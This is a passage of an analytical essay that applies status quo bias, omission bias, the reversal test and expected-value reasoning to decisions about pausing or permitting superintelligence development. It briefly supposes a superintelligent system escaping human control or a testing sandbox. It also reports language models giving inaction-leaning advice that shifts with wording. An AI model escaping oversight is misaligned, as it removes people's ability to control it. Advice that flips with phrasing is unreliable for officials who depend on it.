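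*Revisiting Status Quo Bias* (Xiao et al., 2021) repeated four of the 1988 scenarios with 627 Americans. It found strong support for the bias in three, including the investment choice, but no substantial effect in the fourth, which was about the colour of a car.

Electricity customers in California showed status quo bias in a choice about their own service. Researchers offered the same six combinations of reliability and price to two groups, one of which had a far more reliable supply than the other, and told each group which combination it currently had.

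| Customers' current service | Chose their own current service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

If customers had judged each combination on its merits, the two groups should have made more similar choices. But the groups weren't random. Households with frequent power cuts may have bought a generator, and those with a steady supply may have come to depend on it. Both would then have had a good reason to keep what they had. Bostrom and Ord concede that irrationality is hard to prove in any single study, and base their argument on the much larger body of evidence.

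### Lives saved and lives lost

Status quo bias may come partly from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Almost any big change brings both, so a person who overweights the losses will tend to prefer things as they are. But what counts as a loss depends on the starting point, and describing the same facts differently can change the starting point.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1981 with an imaginary disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They asked one group to choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The expected number saved is the same:

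1/3 × 600 = 200.

In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group was offered the same two programmes, but described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option. When the programmes are described in terms of lives saved, people compare them with 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, whereas describing them in terms of deaths leads people to compare them with nobody dying, and people will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

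*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the study across 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants and found the same effect at about half its original size. Researchers disagree about how to interpret it. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than the stated number suggests. The effect vanished when the wording specified exact numbers, but other researchers have since found framing effects that persist even with such wording.

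Russell's roulette analogy and Bostrom's surgery analogy also have different starting points, survival in the first and certain death in the second. If people respond to superintelligence as they did to the imaginary disease, they will be more willing to take the risk after hearing the surgery analogy than the roulette analogy, even if the odds are the same.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

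Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested for it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They described a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children itself. They asked participants for the highest vaccine death rate they would accept.

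Someone who only wanted to give a child the best chance of surviving would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000, the child's risk without the vaccine. Many participants set much lower limits, averaging about 5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with the higher risk.

In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003), Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed the finding, arguing that much of the apparent bias came from flaws in how earlier studies put the question and that most people weigh the two risks sensibly. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) later pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found a moderate overall effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame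 than when they made decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for this. So people probably judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Omission bias is hard to tell apart from status quo bias because doing nothing usually keeps things as they are. In *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron separated the two with cases in which things would change unless somebody acted, and people still tended to prefer inaction. Maurice Schweitzer later found evidence of both biases, so one does not simply replace the other. Ritov and Baron's cases are the closest to AI policy, because the world will probably change most if legislators do nothing.

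Officials who ask a chatbot for advice may also introduce its omission bias into their decision. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Further studies replicated this and found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse depending on the wording. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should we ban this system?" and "Should we allow it?"

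The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. An official can easily check for these biases by asking a model the same question in both forms, and can ignore the advice if it changes.

### Which way the biases push on AI

The direction of each bias depends on which of the three meanings of the status quo a person has in mind.

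| Meaning of the status quo | Status quo bias | Loss aversion | Omission bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state of the world, without superintelligence | Favours prevention, because superintelligence would change the world | Favours prevention, because a catastrophe is a loss and new cures are only missed gains | Favours prevention, because the company that builds the system is the one acting |
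| Present course, with companies building more capable AI | Favours permission, because a ban would interrupt the work | Favours permission, because a ban would take away cures that people already expect | Favours permission, because the government that stops the work is the one acting |
| Present law, with no permission required | Favours permission, because a ban needs new law | Favours permission, because companies would lose a freedom they have | Favours permission, because legislators must act to pass a ban |

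The overall bias may not favour permission, even though permission appears in more cells than prevention. The cells are not equally important, and most people probably think about the state of the world more often than about the law. The loss-aversion column also depends on the assumption that people treat present health as secure. Anyone who sees death from ageing as a loss, as Bostrom does, might be drawn to the gamble even while thinking of the present state of the world.

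One person can be subject to several of these pressures at once. A senator who dislikes the idea of a world with superintelligence may also be reluctant to vote for a ban, because the senator would then be partly responsible for the ban's harms. Status quo bias would push this senator towards prevention, and omission bias would push towards permission. No experiment has measured which bias would have the stronger effect on a decision this large.

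The public shows little attachment to the present course, at least as campaigners describe it. The Future of Life Institute calls fast, unregulated development the status quo, and only 5% of its respondents wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The share rises to about 16% if it includes those who chose development through normal business processes, which is also a fair description of what companies are doing. That is still a small minority, so if status quo bias is affecting public opinion on superintelligence, it probably favours prevention in most cases. It could push lawmakers the other way, since for them a ban means passing a new law.

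Each side can therefore accuse the other of bias. Supporters of superintelligence can accuse opponents of preferring a world where people die of disease and old age because it is familiar. Opponents can reply that supporters treat the industry's present course as natural, and excuse governments that let it continue because they would only be failing to act. Bostrom and Ord noticed the same problem in the debate over genetically enhancing human intelligence, where opponents could accuse supporters of a bias towards novelty.

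Even a justified accusation of bias doesn't show that the other side is wrong. Suppose someone opposes superintelligence only because they dislike change. If superintelligence would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, they are right to oppose it, though for a poor reason. Their bias is a reason to give less weight to their intuition, but not to independent evidence, such as evidence about whether researchers can reliably control the systems they already have.

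A preference for inaction may also be justified rather than biased. If Foot is right that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a parent who refuses a vaccine that is slightly safer than going without may be following a defensible moral principle. This defence is weaker for a government if Sunstein and Vermeule are right that a government always has some policy and is responsible for it. An official who would accept a million deaths from a delayed cure, but not half a million from a technology the government had approved, would then need a reason other than the difference between acting and not acting. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to elicit such reasons.

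## Apply the reversal test to the pace of AI development

The reversal test is a check for status quo bias. If someone opposes changing a quantity in one direction, one asks whether they would support changing it in the other. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for the debate about raising human intelligence. Some people think that raising it would do more harm than good even if the treatment were medically safe, perhaps because cleverer people would invent worse weapons or get bored more easily. Few of them would want everyone to become slightly less intelligent. The others must therefore believe that society does better at the present level of intelligence than it would at a slightly higher or lower one, and Bostrom and Ord think they should explain why.

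The reversal test relies on the idea of a local optimum. On a graph of the good of society against the level of intelligence, a local optimum is the top of a hill. Most points are on a slope, where a small step one way leads upwards. Today's level could be at the top of a hill, but that would be a coincidence unless something put it there. Anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease should be able to say what put it there. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present one.

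For example, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it did not want shorter ones either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it never explained why the present lifespan should be about right. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass the test, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits and so would welcome their having less. People can pass and still be wrong, because the test can detect only one kind of mistake.

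### Good reasons to leave things as they are

Someone who rejects both changes may have a good explanation, such as evolution. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to optimal, because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for hearts but not for intelligence. Natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, even when those traits don't make their lives better, and it shaped people for a very different environment. A taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce, but now contributes to obesity and diabetes.

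Changing to a better system may also cost more than it is worth, as switching from the American system of measurement to the metric system might. Making everyone four inches taller would similarly require adapting clothes, buildings and vehicles, for no obvious advantage. Bostrom and Ord think higher intelligence is different because society would adapt once and then benefit permanently.

A person who doubts that today's level is the best may still not know whether raising or lowering it would be an improvement. If the possible losses from a change are much larger than the possible gains, keeping the current level may be prudent. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change could bring good surprises as well as bad ones. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music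 or humour. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) is not convinced by this example in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*. The tribe would probably have gained longer lives, but Clarke sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial cultures seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones.

The last explanation relies on a person-affecting view, which gives no general reason to create cleverer people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord answer that people alive today could benefit from a more capable younger generation that looks after them and finds cures. Existing people could also take the treatment themselves. Almost nobody would choose to lower their intelligence by eating lead paint. If losing a little intelligence would be bad for them, gaining a little should be good, unless they already have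 the ideal amount.

### Slower, faster or neither

Bostrom and Ord did not apply the test to AI, but the pace of development is the kind of quantity they had in mind. Suppose that companies will build superintelligence at the end of 2031 if nobody intervenes. A legislator who opposes a one-year delay should consider whether they would support a subsidy that brought the date forward by a year, and vice versa. A legislator who rejects both must hold the surprisingly exact opinion that the end of 2031 is better than the end of 2030 or 2032.

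Most campaigners pass the reversal test easily because they want to change the pace of AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, and its supporters clearly don't want to speed up. Someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible also passes. Only people who would keep the current pace have to explain their position.

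Some people who worry about AI may once have been in this position. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, people concerned about extinction had historically dismissed actively slowing AI down, although "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular strategy. Perhaps they thought a slowdown was impossible rather than undesirable, in which case they didn't have to believe that the pace was right.

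Economics gives another reason to doubt that the current pace of AI development is the best one. Gans (2024) points out that economists usually worry that innovation is slower than would be best for society, whereas people who call for a pause think AI is moving too fast. Both could be right about the incentives. A company that invents something collects only part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to invent, but it also suffers only part of any harm, so it has too little reason to be careful. These two effects are very unlikely to cancel out exactly.

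Could any of the four explanations justify the present pace? Competition rewards companies for making money and staying ahead of rivals, which doesn't guarantee the best pace for society any more than natural selection guarantees happiness. Nor did anyone choose the pace on society's behalf. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

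Transition costs, such as idle data centres after a slowdown, may be enough reason to reject small changes that bring little benefit, but they are a weaker reason to reject a change that would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. A person-affecting view doesn't show that the present pace is best either, because the best date for superintelligence is different for old and young people.

The best explanation is probably that speeding up and slowing down are dangerous for different reasons. Speeding up leaves less time for safety research. If the United States slows down alone, a less careful rival may take the lead. Together, these dangers could make the present pace close to the best for the United States acting alone, but they would not make it the best for all countries acting together. The plan Axios describes calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Someone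 who objects to slowing down only because a rival would catch up should therefore support a joint slowdown, provided inspectors could verify it.

Someone might also want to speed up at one stage and slow down at another. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises Bostrom's suggestion that it is often best to move quickly until companies have a system with general human-level abilities, then pause for weeks or months before deploying it. Researchers would learn most about safety during the pause, because they would then have the real system to study. A person who holds this view could have a good reason to reject a uniform change of pace in either direction.

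Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests another check. A preference probably comes from status quo bias if the person would give it up after learning that their preferred option was not the status quo. The pace of AI development changes over time, so people can check their own views this way. Someone who thought the pace was about right in 2022, and thinks a much faster pace is about right now, should be able to say what has changed besides the pace.

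### The poisoned water supply

Transition costs are hard to measure, so a defender of the status quo can always claim they are too high. Bostrom and Ord devised a second version of the test, the double reversal test, which does not require measuring them separately.

Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause everyone mild brain damage, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would say everyone should have the therapy. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. The therapy still works, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the poison arrived. Should they add more poison to the water to prevent this?

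That would be absurd. But if they leave the water alone, they will end up as intelligent as if they had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the outcome is good in one case, it is good in the other.

"The status quo" could mean the present level of intelligence, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Taking the therapy preserves the present level, and leaving the water alone later means not intervening. Someone who approves of both has already taken into account any risks and drawbacks of the transition, so they can't easily object to the therapy on those grounds in ordinary circumstances.

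In a similar story about AI, an earthquake stops the production of advanced chips for five years. Companies keep using the chips they have, but progress falls to half its old pace. Governments could offset the shortage by funding research into training methods that need half as much computing power. These methods would still work when the factories reopened, so AI would then develop at about twice the old pace unless governments limited it. Without the research, it would return to the old pace.

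| Should governments offset the shortage? | What should they do when the factories reopen? | What this suggests they should do today |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Let AI develop faster than before the earthquake | Speed up |
| Yes | Limit it to the old pace | Keep the present pace, if there is a good explanation for preferring it |
| No | Impose limits to keep the slower pace | Slow down |
| No | Let it return to the old pace | Accept whatever pace results without intervention |

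Someone who gives the last pair of answers may have omission bias, or may doubt that governments can manage the pace well, which would be a legitimate reason.

The earthquake example is less decisive than the poison example. Almost nobody would add poison to the water to stay less intelligent, but many sensible people would limit AI development after the factories reopened. The poison argument also depends on the consequences being the same in both cases. With the earthquake they differ, because safety researchers would have had five more years to work by the time the factories reopened. Someone could therefore accept fast AI development then and still oppose speeding it up today.

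### Large changes, yes-or-no choices and irreversible steps

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. To see how much this matters, suppose the best pace for AI is between a tenth of today's pace and ten times today's pace, and is as likely to fall within one doubling in that range as within any other. Suppose also that results get steadily worse as the pace moves away from the best one in either direction.

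Someone who thinks today's pace is better than both a slower pace *a* and a faster pace *b* must believe that the best pace lies between the two. If *a* and *b* are multiples of today's pace, the chance of this is

ln(*b*/*a*) / ln(100).

| Changes the person rejects | Chance that the best pace lies between them |
|---|---|
| 10% slower and 10% faster | 4% |
| Half the pace and twice the pace | 30% |
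| One fifth of the pace and five times the pace | 70% |

Without further evidence, a person who rejects both small changes is probably wrong about at least one of them. A person who rejects both fivefold changes has a much better chance of being right, but could be wrong even if the best pace lies between them. For example, if the best pace were four times today's, a fivefold acceleration would probably still be an improvement. The plan Axios describes would make development take about ten times as long. Someone who opposes both that plan and an equally drastic acceleration has less to explain than someone who rejects two small changes.

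The test also works only for continuous quantities, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. The choice between building superintelligence and never building it is not continuous. No superintelligence exists, so nobody can ask its opponents whether they would prefer less of it. The test can apply to the length of a pause, because a three-year pause could be shortened to two years or extended to four.

AI development could also stop at any level of capability. People who would freeze AI at today's systems can ask whether they would rather return to the systems of 2022. If not, they need a reason for stopping at today's level. They might say that people have some experience of the dangers of today's systems, but none of the dangers of much stronger ones.

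Irreversible steps cause another problem. On the graph, someone who steps downhill by mistake can step back. If they couldn't, it might be sensible to stay put until they knew which way was up. This could justify leaving the present state of the world alone, but it is a weaker defence of the present pace of AI development, because at that pace companies keep moving towards superintelligence.

### Objections to the burden of proof

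Critics have questioned whether the test puts the burden of proof on the right people. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises debates about imagined technologies in general. According to *Against nanoethics*, he argues that writers first suppose a technology is possible, then treat it as something that demands attention now. He concludes that because ethical concern is scarce, people should direct it at what is already happening.

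This is a reasonable objection to arguing about an intelligence treatment that nobody has invented. It applies less to questions about the pace of AI, because companies are developing AI now. But it is a useful warning to anyone who reasons about what would happen if superintelligence were safe and then forgets that its safety was an assumption. Bostrom and Ord could assume that their treatment was medically safe, but nobody can assume this about superintelligence, because its safety is the main thing in dispute.

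Nordmann also compares the test to a tactic of creationists, who point out that biologists can't give absolute proof of evolution. Clarke thinks the comparison fails because creationists ignore the overwhelming evidence for evolution when they ask for equal treatment for their theory, while opponents of cognitive enhancement have no comparable evidence for Bostrom and Ord to ignore.

Clarke nevertheless argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify what burden the test imposes, that they missed one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. For AI, the burden should be fairly light. If someone can't explain why they favour the present pace, that is a reason to distrust their preference, but it doesn't show whether a faster or slower pace would be better. Clarke also noted in 2016 that no philosopher seemed to have applied the double reversal test in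 print, although Nordmann and Christian Weidemann had criticised it.

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests that status quo bias may be useful because such deep inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. This is plausible for dangers like those our ancestors faced. But they never had to decide how fast to build superintelligence, so an inherited caution about change may be as outdated as our taste for sugar. This caution also doesn't settle whether to preserve a world without superintelligence or an industry that is trying to build it.

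### Valuing what already exists

A deeper objection is that preferring what exists can be rational. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have made a more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its rare material. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*, because we should value the statue itself and not only its beauty. People can also value something because of their relationship to it, as a bride values her wedding dress.

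Nebel uses this principle to defend some cases of status quo bias. In the Bible, Job loses his children and God later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to regret the loss, however good the new children are. Similarly, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could say that either change would damage existing ways of life that are worth preserving, which is the kind of explanation the reversal test requires. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for raising intelligence may be stronger.

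The principle itself is open to question. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that people who care only about producing the best outcome can explain many of these cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Pugh and colleagues give a case that supports this. If Michelangelo had just finished a work called *Eve* and wanted to destroy it to make something better, most people would object much less than they would to losing *David*. Both works would exist, but *Eve* would lack *David*'s history.

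Even if Cohen is right, the principle gives little support to the present pace of AI development. It applies to things that can be worth keeping for their own sake, such as a language, a craft or a university, and a rate of technical progress isn't one of them. If rapid development threatens such things, the principle is a reason to slow down, though not to prevent all change. Cohen wanted All Souls College, Oxford, to keep its identity, which didn't require it to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has added plumbing and electricity over the centuries without losing that identity.

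People who are alive now are also worth keeping. Pugh and colleagues argue that life-extending drugs would conserve existing value, so someone who accepts Cohen's principle could want the cures that superintelligence might bring. But that person would still have to weigh the deaths that a delay would cause against the risk of human extinction, which would destroy every person and institution that the principle protects.

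## Compare the two mistakes and ask which can be undone

The reversal test can expose a poor reason for keeping the present pace of AI development, but it doesn't determine how much risk is too much. That depends on how bad it would be to wrongly permit the technology or to wrongly prevent it, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether people could correct either mistake.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

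Suppose a government must either permit a technology or ban it completely. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if it permits the technology, *L* the loss from that catastrophe, *B* the benefit if there is no catastrophe, and *C* the cost of enforcing a ban. Both *L* and *B* are relative to a world without the technology. The expected value of permission is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

A fully effective ban avoids the catastrophe, gives up the benefit and costs *C*, so its value is −*C*. The ban is better when −*C* is greater than the value of permission, which happens when

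*p* > (*B* + *C*)/(*L* + *B*).

With a loss of 100, a benefit of 10 and an enforcement cost of 1, the threshold is 11/110, or 10%. The units could be lives, dollars or years of life, because only the ratios matter.

The threshold depends much more on the benefit than on the cost of enforcement. Making enforcement five times as expensive raises the threshold only to about 14%. But if the benefit were as large as the loss, the threshold would be about 50%, and if the benefit were ten times as large, it would be 91%. Two people who agree that the risk is 20% can therefore disagree about a ban because they expect different benefits.

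Few real policies remove all of the risk. Suppose a pause removes a share *s* of it, and that delaying the benefit costs *D*. The pause reduces the expected loss by *spL*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > (*D* + *C*)/(*sL*).

If the pause removes 30% of the risk, and the delay and the enforcement each cause a loss of 1, the threshold is 2/30, or 6.7%. This is slightly too high, because when a pause averts a catastrophe, people also get the benefit they would have lost. Including that benefit lowers the threshold to 6.1%.

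A pause can therefore be worthwhile when the risk is too low to justify a ban, even if it removes less than a third of the danger, because people still get most of the benefit. At a risk of 8%, this pause is better than permission, which is better than the ban. The ban becomes better than the pause at about 12%.

A contributor to the online discussion *AI pause can be the best course of action* complains about sceptics who think a pause makes sense only if the chance of ruin is above 50%. The discussion's full title suggests that 5% could be enough. Using the figures above, 5% is enough if the pause removes at least 40% of the risk. That share is hard to estimate because it depends on what researchers learn during the pause and what their rivals do.

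### Four differences between the mistakes

The two mistakes can differ in how much harm they do, how easily they can be undone, who is harmed and how visible the victims are. The first two differences affect which mistake is worse, while the other two mostly affect which one people are likely to make.

Wrongly permitting the technology is the larger mistake if the catastrophe is extinction and future generations count. If only people alive today count, wrongly preventing it may be the larger mistake. Suppose the average person has forty years left to live. Nobody knows how many years a safe superintelligence would add, but if it added four hundred, a ban would be better only if the chance of extinction were above 400/440, or 91%, ignoring enforcement. If it added only ten, that threshold would fall to 20%.

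Reversibility usually favours prevention, since a legislature can repeal a ban and nobody can reverse extinction. But even a temporary ban can do permanent harm, for example if it delays a cure and patients die waiting for it. And a ban that is never lifted could permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

Some forms of permission are also easier to reverse than others. A regulator can withdraw a drug or ground an airliner. An AI company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

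One reason not to leave the decision to the developer is that others would suffer most of the loss. Suppose a company would collect the whole benefit of 10 but suffer only a tenth of the loss of 100. It would gain by going ahead at any risk below 10/20, or 50%. For society as a whole, the limit is 10/110, or about 9%. This difference favours prevention whenever the alternative is to let companies decide. The harm from a ban is also uneven, and falls most heavily on people who are already ill.

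Regulators have a motive to be too strict, at least with medicines. A regulator who approves a harmful drug faces injured patients and their lawyers, but seldom hears from the people harmed when a useful drug is delayed. Anyone who corrects for this motive will permit more.

The correction is less appropriate for superintelligence. Human extinction would leave no one to blame the regulator, and it has no past victims because it has never happened. The costs of a ban could be easier to see, since investors would lose money and data centres would stand idle within months.

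### Waiting in order to learn

The threshold formulas treat the decision as final, but a government can often decide again later. In separate papers in 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry, showed how this affects the choice. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. A community that preserves a forest this year can still cut it down next year, but it can't get back a forest it has cut down. If people will know more about the forest's value next year, preserving it now has an additional benefit, called option value, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This benefit exists even for people who don't mind taking risks.

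Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise brings a benefit of 20. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the loss or benefit by 5%, and that enforcement costs nothing.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, and permit only if the technology is safe | 0.9 × 20 × 0.95 | 17.1 |
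| Wait a year, learn nothing, and then permit | 8 × 0.95 | 7.6 |
| Ban permanently | No benefit and no loss | 0 |

If the government had to choose now between permitting the technology and banning it forever, it should permit it, because 8 is more than 0. But waiting and learning the truth is worth more than twice as much, because the government can then avoid the catastrophe and keep nearly all of the benefit. If it learns nothing, the delay only reduces the benefit. So a call for more research justifies a delay only if someone will do the research and the result could change the decision.

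The research doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose a year of testing detects a dangerous technology with probability *q*, and never condemns a safe one. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × (8 + 10*q*),

which is more than 8 if *q* is above about 4%. Such weak tests are enough because the delay is cheap and the catastrophe is ten times as large as the expected cost of risking it.

Waiting is less attractive if the government might never lift the ban. Let *r* be the probability that it never does, even if the technology turns out to be safe. Waiting and learning the truth is then worth 17.1 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 8 if *r* is below about 53%. If the tests detect only half of dangerous technologies, that limit falls to about 35%.

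### Adopting a technology gradually

A government can also permit a technology in some sectors of the economy and keep it out of others while evidence accumulates. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this approach in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector in their model can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after they proved to harm students' learning.

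Nobody in the model knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever arrive. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *μ* falls at the rate

*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss increases with the likelihood of a disaster, the likelihood that the sector will be unable to abandon the technology, and the severity of the damage. The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore adopt it first.

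In the numerical example that Acemoglu and Lensman give, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and one that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formulas give these results:

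| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% | Sectors that should have adopted, at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. It is complete after a little over 40 years at the lower rate of improvement and after almost 60 at the higher one.

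When the damage from misusing a technology is larger than the output it produces, society should take longer to adopt it if it improves faster. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible loss grows along with the benefit. Another is that when the gains are very large and extend far into the future, a short delay gives up only a small fraction of them. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

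Without regulation, private firms adopt a risky technology too early, and perhaps in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. As one remedy, they consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

None of this shows that superintelligence should take forty years. The inputs are rough. The 20%, for instance, is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that their way of weighing damage against output may not work for existential risk. Their model deals with where people use a technology, but much of the danger from superintelligence comes from building it at all. A system that escaped human control would not stay in the sectors a government had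 opened to it. The model is a better guide to introducing today's AI into schools and hospitals.

The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms appear only when people use the technology widely. If society learns by doing, it learns nothing from a delay, and faster adoption can be better.

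Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 5 a year. One year of full use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. But people also learn from that year whether the technology is harmful. If it is safe, they can use it for the second year, which adds 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The total is +0.2, so it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first year to learn whether the technology is safe.

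This works only if people can stop using the technology. If adoption is irreversible, a harmful technology does its damage in the second year too, which adds 0.3 × (1 − 5) = −1.2 and lowers the total to −1. Gans finds that limited early adoption can be best even then, but only if the chance of harm isn't too high.

Gans mainly has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which earlier waves of computing also brought. Learning by doing is a sensible way to deal with many of these harms, but it would be useless against extinction.

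Testing in a closed environment, or sandbox, might provide some of the same evidence without the same danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a sandbox trial before public release, and then use the results of any trial to choose whether to release or withdraw it. With superintelligence, the regulator would also have to be confident that the system couldn't escape from the sandbox and would behave the same way outside it.

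### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

Waiting for evidence is useful only if the evidence arrives before the irreversible step. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that several of the most basic disputes about AI safety will probably remain open until it is too late to change course. Irving estimates, without claiming precision, a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and calls for a pause now. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving predicts full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

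That is very little time for the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In their example, two years without a disaster lower the chance that one is coming from 20% to only about 18%. We might learn even less about superintelligence from two safe years with today's systems, because it would have abilities they lack.

Irving's argument is compatible with a pause, because Irving wants companies to wait and objects to governments waiting for experts to agree. If companies keep building while governments wait, the companies may take the irreversible step before the evidence arrives. Waiting is pointless if nobody learns anything, but a pause by the companies would give researchers more time to find that evidence.

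When the risk is very high, the case for stopping also depends less on learning more during a pause. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, permitting the technology in the earlier example is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 100 = −40, so even a permanent ban would be better. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should prefer to go ahead unless a pause is likely to produce evidence that helps settle the disputes.

Scientific agreement can come long after the discovery that prompts it. In *Science and speculation*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. Scientific institutions are slow partly because they exclude a lot of evidence that a careful individual would consider. Cotra thinks this caution is useful because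 it establishes facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand.

This history suggests that a pause that ends only when there is broad scientific consensus, as the 2025 statement on superintelligence demands, could continue for many years after researchers had made a system safe. But a government can benefit from waiting even without a consensus. In the example above, tests with only a 5% chance of detecting a dangerous technology were enough to justify a year's delay.

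Some people who accept the case for a pause would save it for later. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists their reasons. Today's models may not be dangerous, and if a pause caused economic damage and no danger appeared, the public might turn against all AI safety measures. A commenter in *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagines campaigners failing to stop GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7, with nothing terrible happening after any of them. By the time a dangerous model came along, people would laugh at the idea of a pause.

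So far this has not happened. OpenAI has released GPT-5 and GPT-6, nobody has suffered a global catastrophe, and more politicians support a pause than before. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that nobody can stop the industry at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, because stopping takes time. It adds that one pause would make a later one more likely. This is plausible if the first pause leaves behind inspectors, laws and agreements that a government could use again, but less so if voters dislike the pause enough to punish whoever imposed it.

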